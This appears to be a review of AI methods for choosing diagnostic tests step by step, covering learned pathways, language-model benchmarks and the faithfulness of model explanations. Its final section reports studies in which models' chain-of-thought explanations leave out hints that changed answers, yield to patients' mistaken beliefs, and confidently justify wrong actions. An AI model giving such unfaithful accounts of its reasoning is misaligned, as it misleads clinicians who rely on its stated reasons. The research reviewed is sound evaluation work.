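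Penalizing a model for each test it requests can also fail outright. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) reports that four existing methods ended up following a fixed stopping rule and gave practically the same result from every random starting point. Something similar may have happened to one algorithm that Muyama and colleagues tried for diagnosing anemia. It stopped after 1.6 steps on average and was right for 26% of patients, while a model acting at random took 1.5 steps and was right for 12%.

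The number of patients is another limit. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning usually needs many training cases, while many clinical problems offer only a few hundred. Muyama and colleagues still got what they call decent performance from about 600 synthetic patients, but the results varied more from run to run. The 1,127 patients in Paris are not many more, and real records are harder to learn from than synthetic ones.

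A model can also start with some medical knowledge instead of learning everything from records. *Data- and knowledge-driven approaches for step-by-step guidance to differential diagnosis*, a 2025 talk by Muyama's co-author Coulet, set out to compare reinforcement learning with an approach that uses language models and medical knowledge, again on anemia and lupus. Training still seems to matter, since in *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) a trained policy for choosing evidence consistently did better than diagnosing without choosing any, while simply prompting a weaker language model to choose did worse.

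### Tests that nobody ordered

The most serious problem with learning pathways from patient records is that records contain only the tests a doctor ordered. If the model selects a ferritin test that nobody ran, there is no result to give it during training. In their synthetic data, Muyama and colleagues filled each gap for lupus with the value from the most similar patient, but for anemia they left the gaps and let the model output "inconclusive".

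Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data*, show why gaps in training data are especially harmful to methods that plan ahead. In their simplest example, a model has a budget of two units. Feature A takes one unit and is useless alone, but it indicates whether feature B or C gives the answer. The best plan is to read A and then the feature it indicates, which uses the whole budget and always gives the correct label. Feature D, a shortcut, also uses the whole budget and is right 75% of the time.

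Now suppose that the needed B or C is missing in a share p of the training records. In those records the model has to guess after reading A, and is right half the time. A model that takes no account of the gaps therefore learns that starting with A gives an accuracy of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1/2 = 1 − p/2

When p is more than one half, this is below 75% and the model learns to prefer the shortcut. More records with the same gaps would not correct that preference. In anemia, MCV corresponds to A, because much of its value is in showing whether to test ferritin or vitamin B12 next. If most records lack the follow-up test, a model may learn that MCV has little value.

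One remedy is to learn only from complete records, but few records are complete. If each of 11 features is missing 30% of the time, independently of the others, only 2% of patients (0.7¹¹) have all of them, or about 22 people in a dataset the size of the one from Paris. The other remedy is to train a second model to fill in the missing results, then learn from the completed records. Rezvan and colleagues tested six methods on eight common datasets. Missing values mainly harmed the methods that plan several steps ahead, and filling in the values often restored the lost performance.

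Their theory assumes that results are missing purely by chance, but hospital doctors order ferritin when they suspect a problem with iron, so patients who were tested are more likely to have low ferritin. A model trained on these patients may overestimate how often the test is useful for everyone else. Yu and colleagues' ferritin data must have the same bias, since a patient without a ferritin result could not have been labeled.

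### Judging a pathway from old records

The same gaps make a trained model hard to evaluate. If it recommends a test the patient never had, the record contains no result to continue with. Using the model in practice would also change which tests patients get, so the old records would no longer represent the patients it sees. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist et al., 2023) sets out what researchers have to assume to estimate a model's performance despite these problems.

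One assumption is that taking a test does not change the value it measures. This is reasonable for ferritin, since drawing a little blood barely affects the iron stores. The other assumption, that doctors based their past decisions to test only on information in the record, is much less likely to hold. A doctor may order ferritin because the patient looks pale or mentions that she craves ice, and write down neither.

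If the assumptions hold, researchers can correct for the gaps by weighting, one of the approaches in the companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023). Suppose one in four patients with certain results then had a ferritin test. Each tested patient counts four times, to represent three untested patients as well. Weighting can't help when no similar patient had the test. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses general models pretrained on tables of data instead of building a special model for each dataset.

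Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, concludes that researchers can judge a new treatment policy from old records only if it stays close to what doctors were already doing. Matsson therefore suggests choosing among the treatments that doctors most often gave to patients in the same state. The same restriction would make learned diagnostic pathways easier to evaluate, but it would also remove much of the reason for learning them, because Muyama and colleagues want to help patients with unusual conditions, for whom old records contain the fewest examples of any given diagnostic sequence.

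The Paris results are also limited because the hospital is a sickle cell center, where inherited hemoglobin disorders are much more common than among people who see a family doctor about tiredness. A model trained there may learn the wrong order of tests for the woman with iron deficiency. No clinician has used the system to diagnose a patient, so it is unknown whether the pathways would lead to better decisions.

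### A study that would settle it

A better evaluation would avoid old records. Researchers could enroll every new patient with anemia at several general hospitals and run the full set of tests on each, whatever the doctor would have ordered. This is feasible for anemia because most of the tests can use the same blood sample. Specialists who had not seen any software output would decide the diagnosis. The researchers could then compare the pathway model, a random forest and the written guideline on the same patients, and no result the pathway model needed would be missing.

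They should also include a classifier limited to the same few cheap tests for everyone, since Yu and colleagues' figures suggest it might do nearly as well. The study would need many more than 114 patients. If exactly one of two systems is right in 15% of cases, a study needs about 470 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

Researchers should also check calibration. A pathway model can in principle give a probability, because the Q-value for naming a diagnosis estimates 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the diagnosis is correct. A Q-value of 0.88 therefore corresponds to a probability of 94%. In their study on synthetic data, Muyama and colleagues reported accuracy, F1 scores, AUROC and pathway length, but not whether these implied probabilities matched how often the diagnoses were correct.

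Matching the classifier's accuracy would not show that a pathway's steps help anyone. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to usual care, a clinician who sees a label, or a clinician who sees a pathway, and compare how many patients get the right diagnosis, how soon, and after how many tests. The labels should come from the pathway model with its steps hidden. If they came from a more accurate random forest, a difference between the label and pathway groups could be due to either the steps or the accuracy.

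## Do language models choose the next test well?

Muyama and colleagues' pathway models had to learn each disease from patient records and could choose only from a fixed list of tests. A large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, has already learned a lot of medicine from text. It can request any test by name and read written scan reports, so it might be able to work through a case without special training.

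### How a simulated case works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which Microsoft built to measure how well models choose the next test. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The model starts with a summary of two or three sentences. For example, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. At each turn the model can ask questions about the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

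A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case report and releases only what the first model requests. It answers a request for a complete blood count but refuses one for "blood work", and it does not interpret results. Suppose the woman with anemia were one of the cases and the summary said only that she was tired. The model would see her hemoglobin of 9.4 and MCV of 72 if it ordered a blood count, and her ferritin of 8 only if it also ordered ferritin. It could also stop after the blood count and guess "iron deficiency".

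A third model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians regraded 112 of these diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, usually because they thought it was too strict. The benchmark also adds up costs, counting $300 for each visit, however many questions it includes, and a large US health system's price for each test.

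Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist physicians in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, to work on the 56 most recent cases through the same gatekeeper. The physicians got 19.9% of cases right, at an average cost of $2,963 a case, and the best physician got 41% right. OpenAI's o3 model, given only a short instruction, got 78.6% of all 304 cases right, but at a cost of $7,850 a case.

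### Five simulated doctors

Microsoft also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that directs one language model through a set procedure in which it plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each result. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis.

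| System | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, a single panel mainly lowered cost. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, although combining several panels clearly improved accuracy. Weaker models gained much more accuracy, and the average gain across all models was 11 percentage points.

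One case shows where the savings come from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

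Across 100 patients, the most accurate setting gets between five and six more diagnoses right than the budget setting and costs about $479,000 more, or roughly $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying to catch a treatable cancer, but not a disease that would clear up by itself.

On the 56 recent cases, ordering tests one at a time also cost less than ordering them in groups, at $3,991 a case instead of $5,084. MAI-DxO was right 83.9% of the time either way. Nori and colleagues still used groups for their main results, because ordering tests singly would make patients wait longer and give blood more often.

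### Objections to the benchmark

The journal chooses its cases for difficulty and teaching value, and a family doctor would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team, since nobody expects one doctor to know every field. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how generalists perform on their usual patients.

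The physicians also could not use search engines, reference works or language models, because the cases are online and a search might have revealed the answer. Microsoft has since relaxed this unusual rule. In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, physicians could look things up and got about 36% right, against 83% for MAI-DxO, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The restriction seems to explain some of the gap, but not most of it. The new comparison still included no specialists.

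A more awkward problem is that the gatekeeper invents results. Case reports leave out many tests, and at first the gatekeeper replied "not available" when a model requested one of them. That reply revealed that the model had departed from the published workup, so Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper make up a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 replies, both real and invented, and found eight that might be a problem and none that gave away the diagnosis.

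A published transcript shows how strongly invented results can affect the diagnosis and the choice of tests. A 63-year-old woman was breathless and swollen, and scans showed thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, so it ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The level was normal. MAI-DxO then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in tissue, to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays. The results of both fitted that diagnosis. The sequence was sensible, but the gatekeeper had invented the results of all three tests.

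The gatekeeper knows the published diagnosis, so the results it invents probably point to that diagnosis more reliably than real tests would. Real results can mislead, as when a ferritin of 50 hides iron deficiency in a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The physicians who checked the replies looked for leaked clues, which doesn't show whether invented results mislead as often as real ones.

The benchmark also contains no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Looking for rare diseases is useful when every patient has something serious. Among ordinary patients, rare diseases have a very low pretest probability, so most positive results would be false, as with the urine dipstick, and some would lead to unnecessary biopsies.

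The *Science* version partly answers this by adding a set of common emergency department visits from hospital records. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these, according to EconoTimes's *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). IT之家 gives this as 1.7 times the physicians' accuracy, which would put them at about 47%. The lead is smaller than on the journal's cases, where MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate, but still large.

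Much of the recent improvement comes from better underlying models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. The panel still seems to help in some cases. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), another Chinese report, describes a patient with falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve damage and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C level and diagnosed scurvy.

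*ActiveMedAgent* objects that MAI-DxO can request anything in free text, which makes its choices harder to audit than choices from a fixed set of tests. This objection matters more for clinicians who want to check the steps. A clinician can compare a pathway through hemoglobin, MCV and ferritin with the written guideline branch by branch. For a patient with an unexplained illness there may be no such guideline, and being able to request anything is then the reason to use a language model.

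### Starting from hospital records

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because doctors wrote them about ordinary patients. For *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built the MIMIC-CDM dataset from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. It covers 2,400 people who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). A model tested on it starts with the history of the illness and has to request the examination, laboratory results and scans.

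Early models did badly. When Hager and colleagues gave three of them all the information at once, they averaged between 59% and 68% accuracy. When the models had to request the information, accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. One model requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of patients with pancreatitis, although the doctors had ordered them for everyone. Another identified only 26.5% of low laboratory values as low, even with the normal range printed beside them. All three models were based on Llama 2, from 2023, and far stronger models have replaced them. Comparing the two conditions is still useful because it separates choosing tests from interpreting the results.

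*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) used the same patients to train a small language model to choose tests. The system, LA-CDM, has two agents that share one model. The hypothesis agent names the most likely disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads this and either requests a test or gives the diagnosis. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct diagnosis and subtracts the cost of the tests from the reward.

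The confidence has its own reward. If c is the stated confidence as a fraction, the reward is based on

log(c) if the hypothesis is right, log(1 − c) if it is wrong

If the hypothesis is right 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.6 × log(0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.1) = −0.98 on average, while a confidence of 0.6 scores −0.67, the highest possible average. The model therefore scores best when its confidence matches how often it is right. Training cut the average gap between the two from 6.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

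| Model | Average accuracy across the four diseases | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that sees every result | 92.8% | $3,793 |
| LA-CDM without the cost penalty | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| LA-CDM | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Untrained model that reasons before each step | 74.9% | $1,480 |

Training made the model both more accurate and cheaper than prompting alone. Its choices often followed guidelines, with ultrasound the most common choice for suspected cholecystitis and CT for suspected appendicitis. But it was 11.5 points less accurate than the model given all the data. For 100 patients spread evenly over the four diseases, that means 11 or 12 more wrong diagnoses in return for saving about $250,000. Yu and colleagues' pathway model, which lost almost no accuracy on blood tests, reached only 37% here because it could not read scan reports.

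### Credit for each test

LA-CDM's reward for a correct diagnosis comes only at the end, so it cannot show which tests were useful. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, try to give each test its own credit. During training, their program samples several possible next steps from the model. If the samples differ, it follows up to four of the options for a few steps each and scores the results:

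score = 1 if the diagnosis is right − charges for the number of tests, their cost and any unavailable tests

credit = score of the chosen step − average score of the options

Suppose the model has the anemic woman's blood count, and the options are to order ferritin, order vitamin B12 or diagnose at once. If their average scores are 0.85, 0.40 and 0.55, the mean is 0.60. Ordering ferritin gets a credit of 0.25, and ordering vitamin B12 gets a credit of −0.20.

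Peng and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 23,377 MIMIC-IV cases. On 750 other cases from the same database, it was right 53.1% of the time and ordered tests costing $36.65 per patient. Without the credit for individual steps, it was right 47.3% of the time and its tests cost $52.30 per patient. CDPR averaged 47.4% over this evaluation and two others, one of them from a private hospital, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 averaged 45.3%.

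CDPR's lead comes from its results on the database it was trained on. On the other two datasets, GPT-5.4 averages 46.5% and CDPR 44.6%. The gap is wider at the private hospital, 37.0% against 30.1%, though CDPR spent a quarter as much on tests there. A model trained on one hospital's records may therefore perform less well at others.

Peng and colleagues also had three physicians rate the models' choices of next step at 300 decision points, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had made each choice. CDPR averaged 4.7 for how much its choice advanced the diagnosis, and the next best model averaged 4.0. These ratings are better evidence about test choice than final accuracy, which also depends on how well a model reads the results. However, nobody acted on the choices.

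The dollar figures in these studies are useful only for comparing systems within the same study. In Peng and colleagues' price list, a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis costs $29.73, so a cheap workup in their study might cost hundreds of dollars in another.

Other researchers make the choice of test a separate calculation. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* has a language model simulate the possible results of each test. The method then picks the test that should shift the probability of disease most, allowing for cost, and stops when no remaining test would shift it much. This is close to Pauker and Kassirer's reasoning about when to test, but its choices depend on how realistic the simulated results are. *GraphDx* (2026) uses a planner that scores tests on a map of diseases and findings, which language models draw up beforehand. Diagnostic success rose from 50–68%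 to 79–93%, and test costs fell by 20–54%. A clinician could in principle inspect the map, much as MYCIN's users could inspect its rules.

### Chest pain in the emergency department

The most demanding test on hospital records is *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026). It evaluates ten openly available models on 400 emergency visits for chest pain, drawn from 9,302 such visits in MIMIC-IV. The diagnoses range from acid reflux to heart attack, and the models have to name each one in their own words.

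The most accurate model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right in only about half of the cases. It also spent the least on tests, a median of $105, so higher spending did not lead to better accuracy. In 139 cases the patient had a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism. Qwen3.8-27B got the diagnosis badly wrong in 30% of these. The lowest rate among the ten models was 24.5%, from a slightly less accurate model, and the highest was 45%.

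Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the models lost by having to choose. They ran each model with only the opening information, and again with the whole record. The share of the available benefit that a model captures is then

(score when choosing − score with opening information) / (score with whole record − score with opening information)

If a model scores 2.4 out of 5 at the start, 3.6 with all the information and 3.1 when it chooses the tests itself, it achieves 0.7 points of a possible 1.2-point gain, or 58%. Most of the ten models achieved between 40% and 80% of their possible gain.

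Many errors came from giving one result too much weight. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically checked only one of the record's three measurements of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. After a normal troponin, some never ordered the CT scan that would have shown an embolism. In Mandell's example, which also starts with chest pain, the clinician orders that scan because the leg findings have raised the probability of an embolism. Better test choice would fix only some of these failures, since in 45% of failed cases the same model was also wrong when given the whole record.

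Four emergency physicians in China worked on the same set. On the 307 cases that Wu and colleagues kept, the physicians scored lower than most of the models and spent more. This is weak evidence that the models are better, because the physicians read machine-translated American records in an unfamiliar program and each saw different patients. Their rates of dangerous misses ranged from 26% to 50%.

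As with learned pathways, the records lack results for tests that nobody ordered. If a model requests one, Wu and colleagues tell it that no result exists and charge for the test anyway. This penalizes the model even when the request is reasonable, and the reply gives it a clue to what the doctors were thinking. Bani-Harouni and colleagues say their model can only learn to be more efficient within what doctors already do. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), a study of when a model can safely end its testing, warns that its recorded cases cannot simulate the effect of different testing decisions. Researchers must either invent the missing results, as Microsoft's benchmark does, or work without them.

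### Patients in care

Language models have chosen tests well on written cases and with mixed success on hospital records, but none of these studies let a model choose tests for patients receiving care. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) reviews the wider field and finds mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept systems, with little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

Some studies come closer but still don't show whether a model can choose the next test. In a study published in *Science* in spring 2026, an OpenAI model diagnosed real emergency patients at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). It was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). But the researchers gave it the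 information doctors had already gathered.

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Asking good questions is part of sequential diagnosis, but the study had no comparison group and did not test whether the chatbot could choose tests. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a tool at a Nairobi clinic that checked the work of clinicians, who still ran the consultations themselves.

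Microsoft plans a study with a US medical center in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO, according to 字母榜. To show that the system chooses tests well, the study would have to let MAI-DxO's requests influence which tests doctors order. It would also have to include patients who turn out to have nothing serious, and count needless tests as well as correct diagnoses.

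## Does the displayed reasoning show how the system reached its answer?

When MAI-DxO orders a test, a clinician can read the simulated doctors' discussion of why the test is worthwhile. She may find it convincing, but it may not be what led to the order. A language model wrote both the discussion and the order, and it can write good reasons for many choices.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

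An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the medicine, and faithful if it describes what produced the output. Atakishiyev and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ways of detecting Crohn's disease from scan reports. In the first, they gave ChatGPT a report and asked for a diagnosis and the evidence for it. ChatGPT answered that the patient had Crohn's disease and cited a loss of folds and slight thickening in the wall of the small bowel. The explanation is plausible because both findings fit the disease. But ChatGPT writes explanations the way it writes any other text, by producing likely words one after another, so nothing guarantees that those findings led to the answer.

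The other system joins two neural networks. The first selects a few words from the report, and the second makes the diagnosis from those words alone. The selected words are therefore a faithful account of the second network's evidence, but they do not show why the first network, which read the whole report, chose them.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what a faithful explanation requires. Suppose a language model writes that the woman with anemia is iron deficient because her ferritin is 8 and her red cells are small. Those findings must affect the answer, so that a very different ferritin would change it. The answer must also depend on them and not on something else, such as another doctor's note already recording iron deficiency. The text must include everything that had a large effect. Barez and colleagues also want the steps to be sound,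 although they accept that a model can reason badly and report it accurately. They don't expect the text to describe every calculation inside the network.

### Learned pathways

The pathways that Muyama and colleagues' model learned from patient records show well how it reached a diagnosis, because nothing outside the pathway, such as another doctor's note, could have influenced that diagnosis.

The software could display the network's Q-value for each option, but that would show only that ferritin, for example, had a higher expected reward than folate, not what in the training records made it higher. A clinician could learn a little more by entering a different value, such as an MCV of 105, and checking whether the next test changes.

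Language models that request tests one at a time also leave an accurate record of the results they had received at each point. But they bring a great deal of knowledge from training, which the record doesn't show.

### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out, usually before its answer. Writing the steps often makes the answer more accurate, and many researchers treat the text as an explanation of how the model works. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 had a method or a safety argument that would fail if the text did not reflect how the model reached its answer.

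A model's written explanation can differ from its calculation because a network does many things in parallel, while the explanation is a single sequence. Barez and colleagues cite a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined remembered patterns for sums of roughly that size with a more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. In medicine, a model might similarly reach a diagnosis because the case resembles others in its training data, then justify it with textbook physiology.

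When a model can't solve a problem at once, the steps it writes are part of the calculation, because it processes its own earlier words as it continues. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend judging faithfulness task by task.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see inside a commercial model, so they test faithfulness from outside. They ask a question, change one thing in it and ask again. If the answer moves, the change probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the change. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) turns this into a score:

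unfaithful share = moved answers whose explanation omits the change / all moved answers

Suppose a hospital adds "the referring doctor suspects thalassemia", an inherited hemoglobin disorder, to 100 records of patients who don't have the disorder. If 30 diagnoses change to thalassemia and 12 of their explanations mention the doctor's suspicion, the other 18 explanations, or 60%, are unfaithful because they leave out what changed the diagnosis.

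An early experiment of this type, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, rearranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position. Models of the time often picked that position on later questions, and their explanations never mentioned it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible*, repeated the idea with three newer models on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Position now had almost no effect. A sentence stating that a particular wrong option was correct had a very large one:

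| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost none |

Afolabi and colleagues searched for mentions of the hint by matching set phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. The hint was also blunt, and developers train these models to follow what users tell them. A patient's mistaken belief is a more realistic source of error. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) found that nine models changed their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief 23.2% of the time on average, and 32.1% when that belief was close to the correct diagnosis. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of cases, but Gemma-3-27B did so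 in half. Suggestions therefore still change diagnoses, but these figures don't measure whether the explanations mentioned them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the written steps may have contributed to the answer even if they are incomplete. That is a fair objection to calling the whole text false, but the omission still matters to a clinician. If a family doctor writes "probably thalassemia" in a referral, and the software returns thalassemia and cites small red cells but not the referral, the specialist may think she has two independent opinions when she has one.

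### Removing a finding

The other common test removes a finding that the explanation cites. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support every reasoning step with words copied from the question, then blanked out those words one step at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Removals also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that the steps were rationalizations. But the models had been wrong on only 8, 14 and 11 questions, so the correction rate is very uncertain.

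The 10% is also hard to interpret, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If the woman's MCV were removed from her record, her ferritin of 8 would still point to iron deficiency. A careful doctor would keep the diagnosis even if the MCV had been one of the reasons for it.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, used a finer measure. They asked each of 30 MedQA questions 50 times, with and without each finding, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted:

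effect = Σ p′ × log(p′ / p)

Here p is the share of responses that gave a particular answer to the original question, p′ is that share after the removal, and the sum runs over the possible answers. With natural logarithms, a shift from a 90% and 10% split between two answers to a 60% and 40% split has an effect of 0.31, although the most common answer stays the same.

In one question, Matton and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the model's answers (0.32), yet none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her refusal of treatment (0.10) and her vital signs (0.07). Someone reading them would have had the wrong idea of what the recommendation depended on.

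Across the 30 questions, Matton and colleagues calculated the correlation between how much a finding mattered to the model's answer and how often the explanations cited it. It was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect match. The intervals were too wide to rank the three models, all of which are now old.

### Noise in the tests

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

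One question concerned a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini gave an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the jaw and palate findings from the question did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did, so Bolla and colleagues counted the heart defect as a real reason for the answer and the facial findings as having no effect on it. But when they reworded the question in three ways without removing anything, one rewording also changed the answer, so the model may simply have been unsure.

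Their figures for all six models suggest that this is a general problem:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For the last three models, removing a supposed reason changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The comparison is rough, since rewording alters the whole question and removing a reason alters only part of it. Still, it weakens the study's finding that cited concepts seemed to matter more for wrong answers (40%) than for right ones (21%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that right answers often come from shortcuts. Wrong answers may also be less stable, and so more likely to change after any edit.

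In *Compared to What*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recommend accounting for noise by comparing every targeted change to a question with a rewording of about the same length. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence that the model relies heavily on gender.

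### Can an explanation predict the next answer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests based on tricks become less informative as models get harder to trick. They instead ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a similar case. For example, a model judges whether a man in his forties with chest pain has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

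score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer and several non-medical subjects. Every model's explanations helped other models predict its answer to the next case, with scores from 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. The test also covered only simple choices between two answers, mostly based on short lists of patient characteristics.

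*Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (2025) examined how small models use patient records to sort people into clinical groups. Every model made reasoning errors that it later corrected without comment, or justified answers with illogical shortcuts. A DeepSeek model made such errors consistently, yet its accuracy changed least when the researchers altered the prompts. A model's accuracy can therefore be fairly stable even when its displayed reasoning is flawed.

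### When one model explains another's label

Some developers use a classifier for the diagnosis and a language model for the explanation. In *DiagnoLLM* (2025), a neural network estimates the probability of Alzheimer's disease. Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, picks the five inputs that seem to have mattered most. A language model then uses the probability and those inputs to write a rationale for clinicians and a plainer one for patients. A dermatology experiment on clinicians' accuracy also used one model to explain another's labels.

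The language model has no access to the classifier's calculation. At best, it puts the post-hoc method's estimate of that calculation into words, so any mistake in the estimate carries over into a fluent explanation. If the model receives only the label, its explanation is a guess.

Displayed reasoning can also justify a wrong label. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked language models to explain 20 wrong actions by another software system. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each confidently justified 16 of them, and Gemini justified 19, often by presenting the mistake as a way of saving money or following a forecast. These were older models and the task was not medical, but a language model could presumably cite the ferritin of 50 to similarly defend a wrong "not iron deficient" label for the patient with rheumatoid arthritis.

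Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that a model explains its own answers only slightly better than another model does. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points from roughly a third. Another model could therefore supply most of what the explanations contributed, probably because models trained on similar text weigh evidence in similar ways. Another model's explanation would presumably do worse for a classifier that relies on something unusual, such as a mark on the image.

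### When checking the steps is enough

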